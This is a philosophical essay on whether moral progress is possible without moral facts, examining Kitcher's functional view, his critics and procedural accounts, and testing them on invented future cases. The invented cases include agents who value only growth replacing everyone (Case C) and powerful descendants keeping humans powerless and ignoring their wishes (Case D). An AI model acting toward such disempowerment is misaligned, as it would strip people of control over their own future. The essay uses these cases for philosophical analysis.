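# Moral progress without moral facts, and how it judges future changes in values

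## What separates moral progress from a mere change in values

Moral progress is a change in moral beliefs, norms or practices that is morally for the better. The most common example is the abolition of slavery. Kitcher (2012) recalls in *Précis of The Ethical Project* that most American colonists in the eighteenth century thought it permissible to own other people, and that the New England minister Cotton Mather even thought it a duty to acquire them. Today almost everyone condemns slavery, and *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, a 2024 paper on what drives moral progress, counts the change among the indisputable cases. Many philosophers agree, yet deny that there are moral facts independent of human attitudes and practices that the abolitionists could have got right and the slaveholders wrong. These philosophers must explain what else makes abolition an improvement. Their explanation will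 also apply to future changes, including changes in the values of later generations.

Kitcher takes an older example from criminal law. Under an early form of the law of retaliation, if a man of standing killed another such man's child, his own child was put to death. Later, the killer himself was put to death. Kitcher thinks this looks very much like an improvement, though hardly a final answer to how crimes should be punished. Smith, in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, lists it among Kitcher's main examples of progress, along with the end of slavery and the extension of legal and political rights to women. Babylonian law preserves something close to the old rule. According to the commentary on the Code of Hammurabi in the Ancient History Sourcebook, a builder's son was put to death if the builder's bad work had killed the house-owner's son, and a man's daughter was put to death if he had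 caused the death of another man's daughter. The Code names no penalty for murder as such, and the commentator infers that murderers were themselves put to death, so the old rule may never have covered every killing. Still, the reform clearly reflects a different outlook, in which the killer's child is an innocent person rather than something the father can lose.

Calling a change in values progress makes two claims, as Buchanan and Powell point out in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*: that the change occurred, and that it led to something morally better. "Better" here is comparative. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), gives the example of women's suffrage, where one can call equal voting rights an improvement on what came before and still criticise the inequalities that remain. The comparison doesn't require an endpoint, and Buchanan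 and Powell assume none; they measure improvement from the status quo.

Mere change, or drift, lacks the second element. It is a change in values that is neither improvement nor decline, or one that happens without regard to which it is. If a people changes its colour of mourning from white to black, nobody need think that it has become better or worse. This description becomes troubling when it is applied to the whole history of morality. Europeans reintroduced slavery in the New World, and later generations abolished it there. Kitcher observes that, on the "mere change" view, both events are just cases of people valuing one thing and then another. Moral history would then be what the philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Albersmeier discusses at length in *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), calls a "lateral repositioning" among equally acceptable options.

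### Better morality and a better world

Far fewer children die young than in earlier centuries. By almost any moral view that is an improvement, but it is not obviously an improvement in anyone's morality. Allan Gibbard makes this distinction in his review of Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. He writes that falling poverty and fewer deaths in war make the world better from a moral standpoint, but that this leaves open whether they are moral progress in the strict sense, which is improvement in the prevailing morality and in its hold on people.

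Buchanan and Powell test the distinction on infectious disease. If a natural change in the environment had wiped out deadly microbes without human effort, the result would be just as welcome, but it would be strange to call it moral progress. Their second, harder case is the roughly fiftyfold fall in European homicide rates since the middle of the fifteenth century. If rates fell because states grew strong enough to punish violence and markets made it profitable to be civil to strangers, people may have stopped killing one another without coming to think any worse of killing. But Buchanan and Powell add that many people have since internalized the prohibition and extended it to strangers, and this change does concern morality itself.

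*Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the recent literature, reports that some philosophers apply the term "moral progress" to any morally desirable change, while others reserve it for certain kinds. The narrower usage matters when the question is whether a change in values is progress, because a society's morality can improve while its living conditions get worse, or the reverse. For example, a society may learn to condemn cruelty to animals in the middle of a plague, and a rich and healthy society may have grown callous.

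### Two quick inferences from anti-realism

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, feels or would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond. The diamond would be made of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise. It is also a fact that the diamond is worth $1,000, but this fact depends on people, since the diamond would be worth more if everyone thought it was. For a realist, the wrongness of slavery is like the diamond's composition, in that slavery would still have been wrong if every human being had approved of it.

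Moral anti-realists deny this. Some accept moral facts but think that they depend on people, as prices do. Others think that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe facts, an idea from which modern expressivism developed. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are meant to be true but never are, much as an atheist thinks of statements about God's will. The Blog of the APA points out that someone who believes that nothing is good or bad has no standard by which to call a change an improvement. The relevant anti-realists here are therefore those who keep moral judgment and explain it without independent facts. They need not be sceptics, since facts that depend on people can still be known, as the price of a diamond can. They need not be relativists either. Relativism makes the truth of a moral claim relative to a person or group, and a realist could accept that, for instance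 by holding that the universe is arranged so that duties differ by caste.

From anti-realism it can seem a short step to the conclusion that no moral change is better or worse than any other. The step is tempting because improvement appears to need a target. Albersmeier quotes an introductory book by Andrew Fisher which reasons that, if realism is false, there could apparently be no benchmark, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* likewise treats the possibility of making sense of progress and backsliding as part of what is at stake in the debate. (Some realists run the thought the other way, from the evidence of progress to the existence of moral facts.)

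Anti-realism is a thesis about which facts exist. It rules out moral progress only if nothing except an independent moral fact could make one moral outlook better than another. Sauer and colleagues describe how someone may hold both that meaningful comparison requires realism to be true and that realism is false. Some cultural relativists argue similarly that comparing moralities requires a global frame of reference and that only local ones exist.

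Many realists accept the added premise, but it is what anti-realist accounts of progress dispute. A diamond can be worth more this year than last, even though its price depends on people in both years. Transport has improved, even though there was no ideal transport system for it to approach, a comparison Kitcher uses in arguing that progress comes before truth. The price analogy has a weakness, because dollars measure the diamond's worth in both years, whereas in a moral change the values we use to judge it are among the things that change.

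If value rests on what people now value, one might infer that present values are the only measure available, so a future with different values will score lower and every departure is a loss. By the same measure, past changes that led to our present values look like improvements. Prinz remarks that our values always seem better than those of the past for the trivial reason that we hold ours and have dropped the others. *Whither Moral Progress?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this worry with an imaginary chart of the differences between past and present morality. The line falls steadily as it nears today, but it would do so, on average, even if values had changed at random. Nor can anyone sensibly extend it to predict that future people will differ from us even less than we differ from ourselves.

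People can judge a future by their present values and still approve of ways it differs from the present. Every difference would count against it only if those values were a finished list, containing nothing that could favour their own revision. Few people's values are like that. John Woolman, the Quaker who became a pioneer of abolition, first felt uneasy when his employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman, though he wrote it. In the years of argument that followed, he appealed to Christian duty, which his slaveholding neighbours also professed, to ask them to give up a practice they accepted. In a present-day example, *moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky uses "progress" to mean roughly change that he endorses, and he would like to find more such changes and get ahead of them. A person can want to be better informed or less partial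 without knowing which present convictions they will have to give up.

It is debatable how much this achieves. Prinz, for example, thinks that people who hope for better values can appeal only to non-moral qualities, such as consistency, stability and fit with the facts. The choice of inference still matters in practice. Someone who accepted that no change is better or worse would have no moral ground for preferring one set of future values to another, while accepting that every change is a loss would give them a reason to stop values from changing.

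### Where the accounts differ

Philosophers who reject both inferences still disagree about the standard of improvement. Sauer and colleagues report that some proposals name one criterion, such as total happiness or a widening circle of moral concern, and others name several, as in Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a government should secure for its citizens. Kitcher bases the standard on the problems that morality serves to solve. Buchanan and Powell begin with examples of progress that most people accept and decline to fix a standard in advance.

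They also disagree about whose standard to use. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey cited by the Blog of the APA, 94% of respondents in Sweden and 7% in Nigeria said that society should accept homosexuality. If each society judges by its own standard, it is unclear why the majority's opinion should bind gay Nigerians, who may see their own emancipation as plain progress, an objection raised in the same article. Imposing one standard on everybody also has a bad history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Enlightenment writers ranked civilisations by freedom alone, and others used the ranking to justify colonial rule. For future changes, the standard could be that of present people, the people who will hold the new values, or everyone whom the change affects.

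Whether a change counts as moral progress may also depend on how it came about. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, imagine an architect who alters a design at random and by luck produces a better house; they deny that the architect has made progress in designing it. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to the free men of the empire. If he did it only to raise taxes and find soldiers, Buchanan and Powell would not call it moral progress without some qualification, however good the result. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines the most extreme version of this idea, that a good method of moral inquiry may itself constitute progress as well as lead to it.

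### Four invented cases

The following hypothetical cases are meant to separate these questions and are not predictions. "Descendants" means whoever inherits the future from present people, whether later humans, altered humans, digital minds (minds that run on computers) or AI agents.

- Case A: Descendants live alongside digital minds that can suffer, and at first give them little weight. After inquiry and argument they come to give these minds full moral weight.
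- Case B: The same widening of concern takes place, but inquiry and argument have no part in it. It spreads only because agents who have the wider concern outcompete agents who lack it.
- Case C: Agents who value only growth replace all others. The replacement involves no conflict and no suffering, and nobody complains of it.
- Case D: Powerful descendants keep humans peaceful and powerless. They give the wishes of these humans no weight.

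## Kitcher and the functional view: progress as solving the problems of living together

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher argues that people invented morality to cope with a problem, and that morality improves when it helps them cope better. He calls this view pragmatic naturalism. It treats ethics as a social technology, which improves by serving its purpose better, even if there are no independent facts for it to match. The view therefore depends largely on whether Kitcher is right about what morality is for, and on whether a morality that serves this purpose better is also a better morality.

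### How the rules began

Kitcher's history starts with psychological altruism in animals. He defines this as a disposition to adjust one's own wishes, emotions and intentions to those one perceives in another, without expecting a later reward. Chimpanzees and bonobos have it to some degree, and he infers that our hominid ancestors had it too. He suggests that it began with care for offspring and spread to other relatives and then to unrelated companions, because weak animals who formed coalitions survived better. Without it, groups of mixed age and sex could not have lived together.

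Our ancestors were capable of altruism, but they still lived together badly. Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, explains that altruism varies in how much weight it gives to another's wishes, whose wishes it responds to, and which circumstances bring it out. An animal may back a companion in a fight but ignore the same companion when there is food around. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when someone does not adjust to another's evident wishes. These failures led to quarrels that took a long time to mend. Smith quotes a passage from *The Ethical Project* reporting that chimpanzees can spend up to six hours a day huddled together when a group is very tense, far longer than they need for keeping clean.

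At some point people learned to prevent quarrels. Kitcher calls the ability behind this normative guidance. At first it was little more than telling oneself "Don't do that!" when an act was of a kind that caused trouble, out of fear of how others would react. Successful groups later built up a conscience by drawing on awe of ancestors and gods, pride, and solidarity. Kitcher sees no special moral motive above these. He thinks many motives for the same behavior are more reliable than any one of them.

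Language also let the members of a band work out rules together. The first rules probably required people to share what was scarce and forbade them to start violence. Kitcher dates the beginnings of this rule-making to at least 50,000 years ago and thinks that people made their rules in small groups for roughly four-fifths of the time since. A small band needed all its members to hold off its neighbours, so it could not safely ignore anyone's wishes for long.

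The early rules had results that nobody had planned. The need to provide enough for everyone gave people a reason to produce more, so they divided their labour and stored food for hard times. Trade with neighbouring bands became worthwhile, but it required some protection for outsiders. Difficult jobs required industry and courage, which people came to admire for their own sake. By the time of the ancient philosophers, a good life included developing one's talents and contributing to society. Kitcher counts this enlargement of human possibilities as a further function of ethics, which grew out of attempts to fulfil the original function of remedying altruism failures.

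Kitcher offers the part about trade only as a "how possibly" explanation, which is enough to show that ethics could have developed without divine revelation or a special faculty for perceiving values. He has to claim more about the original function, because a merely possible origin cannot show what ethics is actually for. The evidence for that claim is thin. The review of *The Ethical Project* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists rival origins, for instance that norms first let people eat together without disgusting one another, or kept poisons and parasites out of the group. Mantzavinos (2012), in *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, doubts that anyone deliberated around a campfire, since rules could have spread because people imitated those who were doing well.

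If one of these rivals is correct, Kitcher can no longer say that ethics began as a remedy for altruism failures, though he could still say that it serves as one now. Park's doctoral thesis, *Authority, Objectivity, and Progress in Naturalistic Ethics* (2024), defends a view close to Kitcher's and bases the authority of morality on its contribution to solving the problems of living together. This kind of argument could hold even if Kitcher is wrong about how ethics began.

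### Progress from a problem

Kitcher understands ethical progress in the same way as progress in transport, as progress *from* problematic states rather than *to* an ideal system. Transport first served to take people to places they could already reach, but faster and more easily, and to places they could not reach before. Cars and aeroplanes did this well but created new problems. People had to build roads and landing strips, coordinate traffic, train drivers and arrange insurance, and they have since become better at all of these. For Kitcher, ethics likewise progresses when it fulfils its functions, original and derived, more thoroughly and more efficiently. He doesn't think this happens often, and he grants that it may be very rare.

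The functional view makes progress easier to recognise. Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, points out that sceptics often ask how anyone can call a change progress without knowing the final destination. If morality has a function, one needs to know only whether the change makes morality fulfil that function better or worse.

Mantzavinos calls the word "function" "crypto-normative", meaning that it contains a hidden value judgment while looking like a plain description. Kitcher answers that functions come from problems, and that the problem of altruism failures is more than a matter of taste. The tensions of early social life would have frustrated almost anyone, whatever they wanted. Someone untroubled by them would lack a normal sensitivity, much as a colour-blind person does. Kitcher is willing to call this notion of the normal a normative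 one, provided we see that it isn't mysterious. We can find out what troubles normal people by observation, just as we found out that they normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes.

This explains well how we could know what the functions of ethics are, but it leaves open whether fulfilling them is good, which is the question the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece raises. A technology can be refined and still serve a bad purpose, as a better thumbscrew does. Kitcher replies by asking anyone who would reject ethics altogether what they would put in its place, since ethics was our way out of the uneasy and limited life of our ape-like ancestors. Hardly anyone would choose to go back to that life. But the reply is weaker against someone who is glad that ethics exists and benefits from a version of it that neglects other people.

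### What John Woolman did not discover

Kitcher argues against the simpler account, in which slavery was wrong all along and the abolitionists found this out. He bases his argument on what reformers actually did, and his main example is Woolman, the Quaker who felt uneasy about writing a contract for the sale of an enslaved person.

Kitcher compares Woolman with Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays when he saw a screen fluoresce. We can explain how the rays made the screen glow and how the glow changed Röntgen's mind. We seem to have no similar explanation for Woolman. Thousands of his contemporaries did much the same things every day and felt no unease, and there is no plausible account of how the wrongness of slavery affected him but not them. Nor could he tell from the feeling itself whether it was a perception of wrongness or a private quirk. Woolman wrote only that he was "afflicted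 in his mind". He became sure that slavery was wrong later, after long discussion with others.

A philosopher might say instead that an act is wrong if it fails a test of reasoning, such as Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Kitcher finds no sign that Woolman, or any other reformer, reached a new conviction by applying such a test. A vague appeal to treating everyone alike would not have settled the dispute, which was about whether slaves were a legitimate exception. A reformer who had applied the test carefully would still have had reason to wonder whether he had made a mistake, because nearly everyone around him disagreed.

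Much of Woolman's journal is argument about Christian duty. It contains no graphic scenes of the treatment of slaves and no full portrait of any individual slave. Kitcher concludes that Woolman's achievement was to reopen a conversation about how people should live together. Woolman had seen that selling human beings might be an altruism failure. His neighbours denied it, but he kept the argument going, and eventually a movement that condemned the neglect of the slaves' wishes prevailed. The conversation was badly distorted because the slaves had no part in it.

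In *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, Rottschaefer (2012) thinks that Woolman did detect something. He appeals to research on how children acquire a conscience. Parents who point out the harm a child has done to others succeed better than parents who rely on threats or withdrawing affection, which suggests that the harm itself helps to form the child's moral judgment. On this account, Woolman's empathy responded to violence against slaves as it would have responded to violence against anyone else. Kitcher replies that the child, unlike the reformer, is learning standards that her community already holds, and that she would learn them the same way whether or not they matched a moral reality.

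The reply works against the comparison with children. The journal doesn't help Rottschaefer either, because we might expect a man whose empathy had detected the suffering of slaves to describe more of it. Still, Kitcher generalizes from a few reformers, whose records he says leave many details undecided, to the claim that the whole history of ethics contains no moments of sudden insight. Discovery also need not be sudden, since mathematicians make discoveries by long argument, without any equivalent of a glowing screen. This comparison doesn't persuade Kitcher, who also rejects realism about mathematics, but readers who don't share that view may find his argument weaker here than he does.

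### Truth as what survives progress

Kitcher keeps a notion of moral truth but puts it after progress. Every prescription, he says, has a descriptive counterpart. The counterpart of "Refrain from A!" is "A is wrong". A moral statement is true just in case it is the counterpart of a prescription that meets two conditions:

- The prescription enters ethical practice in a progressive transition.
- People would retain it through an indefinite sequence of further progressive transitions.

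The definition does not mention moral facts, so it is not circular, provided we can recognise progress without already knowing which moral statements are true. The second condition makes moral truth hard to establish, because nobody will reach the end of an indefinite sequence. Kitcher is confident only about vague generalisations of the kind parents teach their children, such as that telling the truth is right and starting violence is wrong. Even these have exceptions, and he does not expect endless progress to settle every hard case.

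Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, point out that if progress depends on problems, and problems depend on surroundings, a moral statement might stop being true when the surroundings change. Kitcher replies by defending the example of honesty. People need information from one another to get what they want, so a liar typically disregards the listener's wishes. Lying is therefore a general type of altruism failure, and any morality that continued to serve its original function would keep some rule against it. Kitcher admits he is assuming that people will continue to live together and to need information from one another. He regards these as basic conditions of human life and lets moral truth depend on them, which a moral realist would not do.

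The definition also leaves some moral questions without an answer. Suppose that one tradition gives priority to equal shares and another to the development of talent. Each keeps improving by solving new problems, but neither ever adopts the other's priority. Then neither "equal shares come first" nor its denial would survive along every line of progress, so by the definition neither is true. Kitcher accepts that traditions could keep improving forever without converging.

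Sodoma thinks this is the chief merit of functional accounts. If progress had to lead everyone to the same place, some communities would have to abandon much of their way of life to fit an ideal worked out elsewhere, and in practice that ideal has usually been Western. A functional standard allows each community to improve from its own starting point. But this tolerance also raises a worry. If two traditions can progress separately forever, one of them might be a slaveholding tradition. The definition of truth does not settle whether this is possible. The answer depends on whether a morality can progress while neglecting the wishes of a whole class of people, which in turn depends on how to judge a change that serves one function but sets back another.

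### When functions conflict

Kitcher uses the term "functional conflict" for changes that improve something in one respect and worsen it in another. An engineer who makes a journey faster, for example, may also make it more dangerous. Kitcher finds an important case of this conflict in ethics. The first ethical rules were meant to secure enough for every member of the band. The later ideal of a full and varied life shifted attention towards people with unusual gifts, and inequality grew with that ideal. Classical Athens offered some of its citizens possibilities that no hunter-gatherer had, but it also kept slaves.

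A strict rule would count such a change as progress only if no function loses anything, while a generous rule would count it as progress if any function gains, whatever the others lose. Kitcher adopts neither. Abolition might fail the strict rule, since slave labour had paid for the cultivated lives of some slaveholders. Under the generous rule, both the reintroduction of slavery in the New World, which gave planters more scope, and its abolition could count as progress. That would bring back the "mere change" view in another form, since every change would be an improvement in some respect.

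Kitcher proposes that people should instead weigh whole packages of gains and losses against each other, looking back at the problems from which the functions arose. Because weighing requires priorities, his account of progress comes to depend on a view about how ethics ought to continue, which he calls a normative stance. He says that the two are entangled. His own stance renews the emphasis on the original function and extends it from the band to the whole species. It holds that everyone should have a serious and equal opportunity for a worthwhile life, which includes choosing one's own projects and having some success in them. He presents this as a proposal that others must discuss, and he adds rules for the discussion. He returned to the subject in *Moral Progress* (2021).

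The appeal to a stance looks circular. An egalitarian stance makes the egalitarian choice count as progress, and an elitist could use an elitist stance to get the opposite result. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues agree with Kitcher that ethical progress means improving an existing state rather than approaching a fixed endpoint. But they think that his stance has no support except its own coherence, and that he tries and fails to derive an "ought" from an "is".

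Kitcher answers that he never set out to derive values from facts alone. In his view, people inherit a mixture of factual beliefs and ethical convictions and revise it as they go, like sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, an image he takes from Otto Neurath. He uses coherence only to help choose between ways of continuing the ethical project. An ideal of the good should be one that people would accept in the kind of discussion it recommends, and he thinks people would accept his. An elitist would need a rule to separate the privileged from the people whose wishes do not matter, and a way to continue the ethical project under that rule. Kitcher claims that both are very hard to find.

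The first half of this answer is convincing. Reasoning from commitments one already has is not viciously circular, and it is hard to see how else anyone could reason about values. The claim about elitists is more doubtful. Societies have readily sorted people by birth, sex or race, and some hierarchies have lasted for centuries without collapsing into the life of a chimpanzee troop. Kitcher can object that these hierarchies relied on factual errors or invented divine commands, which his rules for discussion exclude. Many did, but the objection would not apply to an elite that made no claim about its own merits and simply preferred its own interests. Kitcher concedes that his proposals cannot be fully justified until others have considered and endorsed them. So when functions conflict, calling a change progress partly means recommending a ranking of the functions, and someone who ranks them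 differently need not have overlooked any fact.

### Equality, or as much as cooperation requires

Smith thinks the problem starts earlier, with the original function of ethics. In Kitcher's own history, altruism failures mattered because they disrupted life together. Smith therefore argues that the function of ethics is to remedy only those altruism failures that would interfere with cooperation. On that description, it would be false that relieving pain is good wherever it occurs, because people ignore vast amounts of pain, in animals and in one another, and still cooperate perfectly well. Relieving pain would be good only where ignoring it would damage cooperation. It would also be false that women are the equals of men, except to the extent that men's failure to treat them as equals would interfere with cooperation.

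Smith adds a cynical story. Suppose men have more power than women, want to keep it, and make only the concessions they must. If everybody comes to believe that women are fully equal, women may press less hard for change because they trust men to make it willingly. The belief keeps the peace and helps men hold on to their position. It would serve the function of ethics very well but be false by Kitcher's definition. Smith thinks this is more or less what has happened.

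Amia Srinivasan, reviewing *The Ethical Project* in the London Review of Books, objected to Kitcher's remark that equality between the sexes grew partly because traditionalists eventually "wanted a quieter life". She argued that this may explain why people came to believe in equal rights, but that the belief is justified because men and women are equal. Glackin, in a review of *The Philosophy of Philip Kitcher*, calls Smith's essay perhaps the most devastatingly critical in the book.

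That book, *The Philosophy of Philip Kitcher* (2016), prints a reply by Kitcher after each chapter, including Smith's. In his replies of 2012, Kitcher had already answered a closely related question from Buchanan, who asked whether the function of ethics was to remedy altruism failures or only to avoid the social harm they cause. Buchanan ties this question to the power of rulers to keep order by fear. Kitcher replied that social tension is the symptom and the widespread tendency not to respond to others is the disease. As with many parasitic infections, the treatment has to deal with the underlying cause. On this reading Smith's qualification is a mistake, because a society that had pacified its women without responding to their wishes would have treated only a symptom.

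This restores the verdict that most people want, but it is less clear why a failure that produces no symptoms is a disease. The distinction matters a great deal in a large society with very unequal power, though it hardly mattered in a small band, where everyone needed everyone else and no arrangement could solve the problem while leaving out somebody's wishes. The most natural answer is that the neglected woman's frustration is itself a symptom, even if she causes no trouble. That seems right, but it is a moral judgment about whose frustration counts, and a history of what early humans needed to cooperate does not provide it. Smith advises keeping Kitcher's history and giving up his account of truth, perhaps in favour of the view that moral judgments express attitudes. One could then condemn a stable but unequal society without first showing that its inequality hinders cooperation.

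### Other candidates for the function

Like Kitcher, David Wong and J. David Velleman judge moralities by what they do for the people who live by them. Sodoma compares the three views, and notes that Wong and Velleman present theirs as forms of relativism. Wong thinks morality functions to promote beneficial cooperation between people and to bring order to the conflicting inclinations within each person. Velleman thinks people who live together need to make sense of one another, which they can do only if they more or less share ways of thinking, feeling and acting. For him, a way of life therefore improves when it makes its members more intelligible to one another.

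The three standards can disagree about the same change. Adopting a strict code of honour may make everyone's conduct easy to interpret, but leave the wishes of younger sons and unmarried daughters unanswered. The change would then do well by Velleman's standard and badly by Kitcher's. Its result by Wong's standard would depend on how well people cooperated under the code and how much inner conflict it left them with. Choosing between the standards would require deciding which function matters most, and that is not settled by the fact that a morality performs all of them.

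### Digital minds and agents who value only growth

In Case A, inquiry and argument lead our descendants to give full moral weight to digital minds. If those minds have wishes that their neighbours can perceive but have been ignoring, the case closely resembles Kitcher's account of abolition, because in both, conversation brings people to recognise an altruism failure.

His discussion of animals, which Smith quotes at length, suggests how such an extension might go. Domestication created something like a society with non-human members. People could then learn to see it as an altruism failure to hurt creatures whose anatomy, physiology and behaviour resemble those of beings they already cared about. Digital minds lack familiar anatomy and physiology, so the case for them would have to rest on their behaviour or on a better understanding of what suffering is. Kitcher's definition also refers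 to clearly perceivable attitudes, but a digital mind might suffer without showing it in any way others could recognise. Defenders of slavery mostly disputed whether the slaves' wishes counted, whereas in Case A people may first have to find out whether digital minds have wishes at all.

If they find that there is, the verdict still depends on the disputes about function. Under Smith's qualification, the wider concern is progress only to the extent that it benefits cooperation, so descendants who could neglect the digital minds without losing anything would have no reason of this kind to give them full weight. If remedying altruism failures matters for its own sake, as in Kitcher's comparison with disease, Case A looks like clear progress, at least while there are few such minds. Kitcher notes that equal opportunity for a worthwhile life could not last if the human population grew without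 limit, and digital minds may be far easier to multiply than people. Giving full weight to enormous numbers of them could leave much less for everyone else. Functions would then conflict, and the answer would depend on the normative stance. Kitcher would have people discuss such a stance in an ideal conversation that includes all human beings, present and future, so somebody would have to propose admitting the digital minds.

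Case C, in which agents who value only growth replace everyone else, raises a more basic difficulty, because these agents may not have the problem that ethics arose to solve. By stipulation, the replacement involves no conflict, suffering or complaint, so it involves no altruism failure either, unless some wishes go unmet without complaint. The functional view's judgment of the case depends on how the agents live.

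They might still get in each other's way as each seeks its own growth. They would then have a problem of living together, but it would not come from limited altruism, since they have no altruism at all. They would resemble the rational egoists of game theory, whom Kitcher contrasts with the creatures in his own history. Such agents could bargain, draw up rules and improve them over time. That would be progress in a technology, but probably not moral progress, because each agent would respond to another's wishes only as a means to its own growth. As the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece observes, some possible systems of norms are not recognisably ethical.

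Alternatively, the agents might work towards a single shared goal and never fail one another. Adams (2012), in *Genealogies of Ethics*, asked whether preventing all altruism failures would really be a great joy, and Kitcher replied that a world without them would be "a splendid thing". He also says, in answer to Braddock and Rosenberg, that "for fully self-sufficient angels there is no such project" as ethics. These remarks are compatible, because people in the splendid world still have wishes that others sometimes cannot satisfy, while the angels need nothing from anyone. In the splendid world, those who lose out understand the reasons and accept them as their own. The growth-seekers are more like the angels, so the absence of altruism failures among them is not an achievement, because the conditions for such failures are missing.

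Wong's and Velleman's functions fit Case C no better. Agents with one simple value have no inner conflicts to settle and would easily understand one another. Either these functions no longer apply, or the growth-seekers fulfil them better than any human society has.

So by the measure of the original function, the replacement is neither progress nor decline. The derived function gives a different result, because a world devoted entirely to growth has no room for the variety of human lives that ethics had made possible. Kitcher could call this a terrible loss. But he challenges those who reject ethics to name a better human alternative, and that challenge doesn't work against beings who are not human and would not return to the quarrels of a hominid band if they gave ethics up. The original function also gives present people no reason to prefer descendants who still have the problem to descendants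 who lack it. In the same way, a disease can end because doctors cure it or because there are no more patients. To explain why the second outcome is worse, Kitcher has to appeal to the value of the patients' lives, which belongs to his conception of a worthwhile life and not to the function that ethics originally served.

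## Progress defined by how the change is made

Kitcher leaves conflicts between the functions of ethics to discussion, and he thinks that people who discussed them in the right way would accept his egalitarian ranking. But if the right kind of discussion can settle conflicts that the functions alone can't, perhaps a change in values is progress because of how people arrive at it, regardless of what the change is.

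### The ideal conversation

Kitcher wants the whole species to work out its rules together, as small bands once did. All human beings take part in his ideal conversation, "including those who will come after us". Nobody could hold such a conversation, and he expects an attempt would produce a din, with most people insisting on their own scripture or tradition. But smaller groups of people with different ways of life can talk, and use the ideal to judge how well their discussion is going.

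Some of Kitcher's conditions concern factual knowledge. Participants must have no false beliefs about the natural world, which he takes to rule out belief in a god who issues commands. They must also know how their actions would affect others, what those others want, and how those wants would change once everyone had heard everyone else's.

The remaining conditions concern how participants respond to one another. Participants first drop wishes that conflict with the parts of morality on which all agree. Then each person sees what the others want and gives it some weight in their own preferences, which Kitcher calls primitive mirroring. If a miller wants to dam a stream and a fisherman wants it left alone, a neighbour who sympathises with both may still be unable to choose between them. In extended mirroring, she also considers how other villagers react to the two wishes, how they assess one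 another's reactions, and so on. She needs a "scheme of balancing" to combine all this into an overall judgment. If the villagers still disagree, they explain their schemes to one another and discuss them.

Kitcher accepts that even this may fail, in which case he would let willing groups try their preferred answers on themselves. Others should tolerate such a trial if they agree that the question is open and that the group would have deliberated well had its factual beliefs been true.

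Kitcher is encouraged by loving families and close communities, which often work through hard problems together. But family members usually start with affection and a good deal in common, and the conversation he proposes is needed most among people who have neither. He also bans appeals to divine commands, which removes many real disagreements before the discussion starts. Woolman's appeals to Christian duty would have broken this rule, though Kitcher thinks the debate about slavery led to progress in spite of them.

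### *Moral Progress* (2021)

In his Munich Lectures in Ethics, published as *Moral Progress*, Kitcher develops the ideal into a method he calls democratic contractualism. In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) explains that he wants moral progress to depend less on luck and involve less bloodshed. His examples of moral progress are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love.

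Kellogg (2022) lists the method's eleven principles in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*. The method starts from a complaint. A situation is problematic at first sight if a person or group resents that accepted morality permits it. Representatives of the group facing the complaint, who are well informed and disposed to sympathise with the people making it, then consider whether it is urgent. If it is, a moral inquiry follows. All stakeholders' perspectives are represented, and the participants consider only proposals that fit the best available information. A proposal is a justified resolution if the participants in an ideal conversation, representing the stakeholders in both the old situation and the new one, would endorse the change. A change in moral practice is progressive if and only if people would retain it through an indefinite sequence of justified resolutions.

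In *The Ethical Project*, Kitcher used a test like this only for moral truth. He now requires progress itself to pass it. So nobody can be certain that abolition was progress, but we can be very confident, because a conversation could reverse it only if the people who would be enslaved agreed.

A method that relies on complaints will miss oppressed people who do not complain. Kitcher therefore distinguishes two kinds of problem. In problems of exclusion, others ignore the complaints of the oppressed. In problems of false consciousness, the oppressed have adopted their society's judgments about them and do not protest, as when women accepted that certain ambitions were not for them. He adds that, to deal with false consciousness, societies should periodically review whether they are justified in treating some ideals of life as unsuitable for some groups, even if nobody has challenged this.

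The book includes comments by Amia Srinivasan, Susan Neiman and Rahel Jaeggi. One commentator, whom Kellogg quotes, objects that much moral progress came through power, not conversation, as the dominated eventually seized some of the power used against them. Kellogg finds this model too simple, but he also doubts that talk is enough, pointing out that nobody invited the suffragists to converse. He thinks people's preferences rest on habits, which discussion alone rarely changes and open conflict sometimes does. One of his examples is assisted dying, where he thinks it took the conviction of Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who had helped patients die, to move the American debate beyond whether such deaths were suicide or homicide.

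Kitcher can accept most of this history. He defines progress by what an ideal conversation *would* endorse, so abolition can be progress even though it took a civil war to achieve it in the United States. But this makes his view less of an account of how changes are made, because the conversation that qualifies abolition as progress never took place, and the war that brought it about has no bearing on whether it qualifies. Anyone who thinks it matters how a change actually came about needs a stricter view, on which a change counts as progress only if something close to the right conversation produced it. The difference matters for changes that spread by selection without any deliberation, which Kitcher's view could count as progress and the stricter view could not.

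### When the procedure is all there is

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* uses Kitcher's book to test an idea adapted from John Rawls, who distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. If one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, the procedure reliably produces equal shares, which we already knew to be fair. A criminal trial is meant to convict the guilty, a result we can also define in advance, but it sometimes fails. A series of fair bets has no correct result defined in advance, and any distribution of money it produces is fair because the bets were fair. Pure proceduralism treats moral progress like the bets, so a change is progress solely because the right procedure produced it.

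This view is appealing because nobody has to know the ultimate goals of morality. We can study the clearest cases of past progress and work out what kind of conversation they approximated. This assumes they all approximated the same kind, and *Prospects* concedes that history might show otherwise.

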